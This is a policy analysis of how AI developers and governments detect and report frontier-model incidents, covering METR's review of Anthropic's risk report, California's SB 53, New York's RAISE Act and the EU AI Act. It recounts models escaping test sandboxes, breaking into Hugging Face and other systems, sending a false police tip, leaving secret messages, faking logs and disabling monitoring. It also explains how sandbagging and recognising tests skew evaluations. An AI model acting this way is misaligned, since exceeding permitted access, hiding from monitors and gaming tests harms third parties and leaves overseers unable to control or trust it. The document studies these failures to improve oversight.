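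In its Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or to be severely misaligned without anyone knowing, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they were. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

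Their reason affects how long the conclusion will hold. If training has made a model trustworthy, there is some hope that the same training will work on its successor. But if a model is safe because it isn't good enough at evading its monitors, its successor may be good enough. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes this more worrying.

The three reviewers are harder to dismiss because they had the internal version of the report, not just the public one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Other tests support their view. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried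 out with a researcher from Redwood Research, had also found some.

The review was still fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, without the inside access that other METR staff had for the study of research speed. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. They made small changes after hearing its comments but kept their conclusions. A right to veto is a concern even if a company doesn't use it, because readers never learn about vetoed reviews.

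### Finding out what the models had done

Anthropic's incidents show more directly how well a company can observe its own models. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet.

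To find these cases, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task. The search missed a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering files to share with METR. The outside review therefore helped before METR had written anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known cases and no others as severe. Anthropic notified the affected organizations.

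Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found another incident itself. It was testing the hacking abilities of a model called Claude Mythos 5, with the model's usual safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own account on August 4, so the authority informed the public and the company had to respond. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor security and to two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

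On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

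The false tip probably did little harm, because the police had marked it as spam. They had no reason to know that an AI company's model had sent it. Anthropic had the transcript but needed to look at it. The company took two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the October cases as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

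Any capability threshold might have missed the tip, because even a weak model can fill in a web form. An event trigger could have caught it, provided the reporting deadline ran from the date of the event or the company had to search its records at fixed intervals. Otherwise, a company that searches less often has less to report. Roche had less to report while thousands of reports sat unread in its patient support program.

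### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had to make similar judgments that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, it disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. As with biological risk in 2025, the company announced this before reaching a firm conclusion. It also paused some training, partly because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

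A second pause followed in September, after an unreleased research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the system for shutting the model down had also failed. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It admitted that safety cases as rigorous as aviation's were still an aspiration.

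Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

This is close to the situation a residual-risk trigger is meant to catch. OpenAI tested a finished or nearly finished model and decided that it wasn't good enough to release, without anyone outside first having to discover an incident. Yet its framework ties reports to incidents, so it didn't require OpenAI to tell a government that it had rejected the model or to hand over the test results. Officials could read about the decision in the newspapers, but they wouldn't learn how deceptive the model was or whether staff were still using it.

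The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. It scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. In its system card, the published account of the model's testing, OpenAI also noted more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

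### When a model recognizes a test

That last finding weakens the others. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, it will misbehave in about 10 of the 100 it fails to recognize, so the company will measure a rate of about 1 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Running 100,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1 percent.

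Capability tests have the same weakness. If a company's alert threshold is 60 percent, a model that could solve 64 percent of a set of dangerous problems might deliberately get some wrong, score 55, and avoid triggering the alert. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Anthropic's August report treats it as a possible threat.

How often current models do either is uncertain. Researchers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that a task looks like a test, but a model may also recognize a test without writing so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe". METR raised a similar concern in March about the company's earlier report on sabotage, according to PulseAugur. A model that recognizes a test also won't always behave better in it. In the July incidents, Claude had been told that the systems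 it was attacking were simulated, which may have made it more likely to attack them.

Better-disguised tests help until the models learn to recognize those too. Researchers can also compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real work. A large difference would be a warning. This comparison requires internal transcripts, which few people outside the companies could access until recently.

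### Assessors inside the companies

METR had already tried a shared assessment of four companies, with the cooperation of all four: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considered whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

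On October 15 Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. It gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. These terms are clearly better than those METR had agreed to earlier for the misalignment review. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers to demand documents and order changes.

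OpenAI followed a month later with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workplace, a process for resolving disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

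The scopes are fairly narrow. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. The last two questions bear directly on the problem of models that recognize tests.

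Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but thought the pilot fell short of the promise. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its work. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

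Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. METR has a similar right at Anthropic and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. If assessors lacked such rights, readers might take a weak finding from a restricted study as reassurance. But these rights do not give a government the missing evidence, and neither company has presented its assessors as a way to notify a government.

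### Acting against commercial interest

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will act on its own bad test results. OpenAI faced close competition, the release was only weeks away, and it could have set a lower standard without outsiders knowing the model's scores. It lost little, since a replacement came out in November, but it couldn't have been sure of that when it decided.

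The training pauses are weaker evidence. Both followed security failures, and the first came after agents had broken into another company, a breach that would have been hard to keep secret. OpenAI also had its own reasons to regain control of models that were running commands they shouldn't have.

Anthropic's statement that it had met its research threshold is harder to interpret. The admission makes regulation more likely, but an investor who reads that AI may soon double a company's rate of progress could easily take it as a reason to buy shares. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, apart from its safety policy, because securities law penalizes companies that leave important facts out of a filing. Letting METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, even with the redactions, seems more clearly against Anthropic's interests.

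In all of these cases, the company acted or at least disclosed something. Decisions that a model is below a threshold attract less attention and are much more convenient for the company. METR's review of the August report is the main case in which outsiders with access to private evidence checked such a decision, and METR thought Anthropic had plausibly got it wrong. One case can't establish how often such decisions are wrong. A better test would be to give outside experts the evidence behind a random sample of decisions from several companies, without telling them what the company had concluded, and count how often they agreed with the company.

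## California's incident-reporting law and the Hugging Face break-in

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, but an official from the office that receives the reports told lawmakers that the incident didn't qualify. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face noticed it and both companies chose to disclose it.

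### What companies owe the state

A measured trigger determines which models the law covers. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the San Francisco Public Press, those developers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI when the governor signed the law.

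Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

The companies must also assess the risk from using their own models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". They are due whether or not the company has found anything worrying, so this isn't a self-assessment trigger, and Cal OES can notice when a summary is missing.

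The duty to report incidents depends on the company's judgment. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In the report, the developer only has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and say whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report later, but SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand more.

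Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, whereas the GDPR's maximum fine for not reporting a data breach is at least 2 percent. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

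### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Much of the definition depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

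The table paraphrases the four parts of the definition and applies each to the break-in.

| Part | What must happen | The Hugging Face break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury | no known injury |
| 2 | a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | no known harm on that scale |
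| 3 | a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| 4 | a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk; certain evaluations don't count | arguable |

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16. OpenAI hadn't yet connected the attack to its own test when Hugging Face stopped it. OpenAI went public on July 21. METR later found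 that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about the first three parts of the definition, because the first and third require an injury and the second requires a catastrophe. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct that the law associates with catastrophe, but conduct alone does not satisfy any of these parts.

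The 24-hour deadline has the same limitation, because it covers only incidents that already meet the definition. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and gets into the controls of a water treatment plant, where it could poison people at any moment. Unless the agent deceived its developer, the developer could wait to report the incident until somebody was hurt without breaking this law.

### The deception clause

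The fourth part is harder to dismiss, and it is the only one that can apply before anyone has suffered harm. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. A model that falsifies records its developer relies on is deceiving the developer, and probably also subverting the developer's monitoring.

The exclusion for evaluations appears only in the fourth part, and it covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking by having the models attack targets it had given them, and nobody has suggested that it wanted them to falsify its logs. News reports often described the exclusion more broadly and gave the evaluation as a reason OpenAI didn't have to report. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind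 of test OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that the deception was part of the hacking the test was meant to bring out. The company would have a better argument on the clause's last condition, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents were trying to score well on a test, and it isn't obvious that their deception made an attack with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage more likely. But several hundred agents had coordinated a break-in that nobody asked for and hidden some of what they were doing, which anyone worried about a much larger attack would want to know.

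Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether OpenAI had to report under the fourth part. That makes the fourth part a significance trigger, and the company is the first to decide whether it has been met. Snow testified about two weeks before METR published its report, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Cal OES defended its position to Mission Local in September, but it spoke in general terms and didn't address the deception clause.

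A later discovery fits the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The agents were doing actual work, so OpenAI would find it much harder to invoke the exclusion for evaluations. It would still be a matter of judgment whether the agents used deception and whether they materially increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI published the finding, but it is not publicly known whether the company also filed a report with Cal OES.

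### How the legislature narrowed the bill

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Wiener then introduced SB 53. In July 2025 he broadened it, drawing on recommendations from AI experts whom Newsom had convened, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

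The July draft would have required a company to report the theft or unauthorized modification of a model's weights if this could lead to safety risks. On September 5, a week before the final votes, lawmakers limited the duty to cases that result in injury or death. According to the San Francisco Public Press, other late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for outside audits, and narrowed whistleblower protection to employees in critical safety roles. One change made the law stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

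Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they couldn't answer questions about who had made the edits. His communications director said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

The injury requirement is hard to defend for stolen weights, because a thief can train away a model's safeguards and use the model months later. A report at the time of the theft might help the police recover the weights, or at least warn other agencies what to expect, but a report made after somebody has been hurt comes too late to do either.

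The July draft's broader wording about weights probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents weren't accused of stealing or altering a frontier model's weights. The injury requirement that mattered in July 2026 was in the third part, on loss of control. If that part had also covered break-ins, OpenAI would have had to report within 15 days of learning what its agents had done.

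### Did the law fail?

Critics think SB 53 failed its first serious test. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the state could have triggered it in several ways. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said mandatory audits could have helped prevent the incident. These claims are hard to check because nobody knows what the audits would have found. Wiener was also running for Congress partly on his AI record, and in July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

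The state says the law worked as intended. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident". Newsom's office added that lawmakers had designed the law to be updated as threats changed.

The Cal OES statement is true, but it answers a broader complaint than the critics made. Other laws deal with ordinary hackers who steal an AI company's customer list. But in July, frontier models escaped their developer's control and attacked another company without human direction. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". By that standard, SB 53 should have covered the July incident but didn't, even if Snow applied the definition correctly.

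Newsom's office has a better point about updating the law, but the yearly review in the statute doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Each year, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It could therefore keep recommending changes to which companies the law covers without anybody reconsidering what those companies must report.

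The state lost little information about the break-in itself by not getting a report. OpenAI announced the break-in publicly within days of learning about it, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. The short statement that SB 53 requires would probably have contained less information than OpenAI's post.

An earlier report could have been much more useful. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, Reuters later tied the company to an incident that month in which agents hijacked a German website. If the law had required a report whenever a developer found its agents operating outside their permitted environment, officials might have heard about the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They might not have been able to stop the attack, but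 they could have asked OpenAI what it was doing to contain its models.

The public investigation couldn't fill this gap. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. At the company's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could describe in detail what the agents did, but could say much less about what OpenAI knew in May and June.

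A wider duty would produce more reports, some of them trivial. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's lawsuit. If each of the five large developers had that many cases in a year, Cal OES would receive about 400 reports. The EPA gets about 550 chemical notices a year, and its backlog shows that this can be too many for a small staff. But 400 reports would not overwhelm an office with people assigned to read them.

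### New York's broader wording

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took a different approach to incidents that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The version awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in September 2025 required companies to report theft or escape of a model, loss of control, unauthorized use, or a model acting without a user's request, if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for one of the bill's sponsors told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm.

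The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met that test, because OpenAI lost control of its models and they attacked an outside company. But OpenAI could still have argued that agents looking for test answers didn't increase the risk of critical harm. New York's bill replaced an injury, which is fairly easy to recognize, with a judgment about risk. This would cover more of the incidents officials want to hear about, but it would also give companies more room to decide that an incident doesn't count.

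New York's bill gave officials stronger tools for checking those decisions. It let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read most of the passages a company had removed from its published safety plan, and it set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. California lets companies redact their published documents if they describe and justify what they removed. Companies must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't give the state a right to see it.

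These were the terms before Hochul signed, so the enacted law may not contain all of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the laws New York and Illinois later passed as stricter than California's.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and supported it only after Newsom signed it. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

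The monitoring proposal addresses the first step of any trigger, which is looking for the risk. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers an incident, and in July Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and probably the similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterward. It wouldn't cover agents that acted against OpenAI's own systems, such as the internal agents that disabled monitoring, because no third party would be involved. It also wouldn't cover the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, because filling in a public web form doesn't bypass any security.

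SB 53's duty to report incidents already covers unreleased models, and Cal OES has to ask whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI had no duty to report in July, mainly because nobody was injured. Extending the law to models in training would therefore do little unless lawmakers also changed the definition of an incident.

Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one expert said that large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb new security costs, while competitors may not, which could protect OpenAI's lead. Calvin found the company's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" given its earlier behavior, but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. On August 3, Hugging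 Face's chief executive had already called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and lawmakers don't appear to have amended SB 53 in time. They did pass two bills on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), these create a state-recognized auditing framework that includes independent verification organizations. The framework could help build a supply of auditors, but it doesn't change which incidents a frontier developer must report.

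In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety. On October 27, the Assembly held an oversight hearing on SB 53, where lawmakers questioned company executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Anthropic had written to Newsom that month, saying courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

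### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated another part of SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by not following its own safety framework.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to comply with the law. In it, the company said it would assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The tiers would determine the safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the published test results for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

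OpenAI had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework* and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't include a loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI had therefore promised a loss-of-control rating for each new model, but it published none for the model it released less than two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. That may explain why it used that framework, but not why the promised tiers were missing from its published summaries. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers and kept them private. It would then have to argue that it had promised to assess the models but not to publish the tiers, and that the summaries were complete enough without them.

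No court has ruled on the allegation. If the attorney general sued and a judge counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a similar accusation in February over an earlier release, and OpenAI rejected that accusation too.

Whatever a court would decide, the Midas Project could make its case from public documents by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it had published. Anyone can repeat that comparison. If OpenAI had judged an incident too minor to report to Cal OES, nobody outside the company could have checked that judgment in this way. However, a company can avoid such accusations by promising less, because it chooses its own rules, as Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune.

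### The state's lawsuit

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and had misled the public about it (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's much older and broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. To win under those laws, Bonta must persuade a judge that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive, or that they endangered the public enough to be a nuisance. He doesn't have to show that the break-in met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

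The state's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also describes later discoveries, including attacks on foreign government databases of health information and on OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents gained administrator access. It accuses the company of failing to follow its internal policies, which could also violate SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

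Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations, and it would take 400 to match the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money.

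OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company pointed out that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic's and Meta's AI agents also broke into other organizations' systems. But it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, which the state still has to prove.

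The state learned most of what it knows about OpenAI's other incidents by investigating. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, announced in his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told his office about the 80 losses of control only after the Hugging Face attack had drawn the office's attention. None of those cases is known to have been reported to the state under SB 53.

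Even subpoenas have brought in limited information so far. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and supplied mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will keep doing so. If the state is right, a short mandatory report on each incident would at least have given investigators a list to start from.

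### What is known about reports filed

Cal OES has set up an online portal where developers can confidentially submit incident reports and summaries of internal risk, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can also report incidents there. By early December 2026, there was no public count of submissions. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

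Both kinds of document are secret because the statute exempts them from California's public records law. The exemption has a good reason, since a description of how a model escaped could help another model escape or help a hacker. After considering the risks, Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Starting January 1, 2027, it must also produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and the names removed.

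That first report may contain very little detail, because with only five large developers it will be hard to describe an incident without revealing whose it was. It may also contain no incidents at all. If Cal OES thinks that even the Hugging Face break-in was below the threshold, the report could count zero incidents even if there had been dozens of escapes. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out the law, Ziosi (2026) concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

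The summaries of internal risk would be easier to check. On the default schedule, five companies should have sent about 15 by the end of September. If Cal OES had received nine, it would know that some were late or that some companies had chosen a slower schedule. The yearly report doesn't have to include the number of summaries received, although publishing it would reveal nothing about any company's models.

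## The European Union's notification duties for large AI models

California's duty to report an incident begins after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act adds an earlier duty with a measured trigger. A developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that training a model will use more than a set amount of computing, however safe it believes the model to be.

The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs while training the model. California's threshold is ten times higher, so any model that meets it also exceeds the EU's. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model this size at tens of millions of euros.

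Above the threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider, usually the developer, to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers allocate computing power well in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. If a company reserves chips in March for a training run that will pass the threshold in June, its two weeks should start in March.

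A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception. It must show that the model's "specific characteristics" keep it from posing systemic risk, and DLA Piper (2025) explains that such arguments concern the model's capabilities. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the classification stands. The provider has to notify the Commission even if it thinks its model is an exception. By contrast, an organization that thinks its data processing is safe enough, or a farmer who thinks clearing a paddock is insignificant, never has to make that argument to a regulator.

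A provider must also notify the Commission if a model trained with less computing has high-impact capabilities. The provider has to judge those capabilities itself, so this duty works more like a significance trigger. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

### Estimating the training compute

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

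The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe this method and another based on the hardware. PPC Land reports an example from the guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold.

Now suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24

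This is 4 percent below the threshold, so the company might conclude that it needn't notify. But under the Act's preamble, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data also count if they are meant to improve the model before release. If these added 10 percent, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^25 and the company would have to notify. It could still argue that some of the extra computation was for experiments that didn't contribute to the final model.

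The hardware method multiplies the time the chips ran by their maximum speed and by the share of that speed they actually achieved. Suppose the company used 5.5 million chip-hours on chips that can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At 45 percent of that speed, the total is 8.8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold of 10^25. At 55 percent it is 1.08 × 10^25, so whether the company has to notify depends on the efficiency figure it uses.

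The formula can also overstate the total when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. If this model used 40 billion of its 200 billion parameters per token, the company would be right to count only those 40 billion, and the estimate would fall to about 1.9 × 10^24.

The company should have records of its chips and training data, whereas EcoHealth didn't have the laboratory's records. According to PPC Land, the notice must include the estimate and the method, so officials can redo the calculation. The arguments also matter only near the threshold, since a company that trained a model with 10^26 operations would have to understate the figure tenfold to avoid notifying. Outsiders can sometimes roughly estimate the figure themselves, so a missing notice is easier to detect than a missing judgment about risk.

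### Reports after the first notice

Article 55, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk and to protect the model against theft and attack. The provider must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

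"Without undue delay" could mean almost anything. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it specific deadlines.

| What a signatory sends to the AI Office | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| its safety framework | five business days after adopting or updating it |
| a report on the model's risks and safeguards | by the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
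| an updated report on its most capable models | generally at least every six months |
| first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure | two days |
| first report of a serious cybersecurity breach | five days |
| first report of a death | ten days |
| first report of other serious harm | 15 days |

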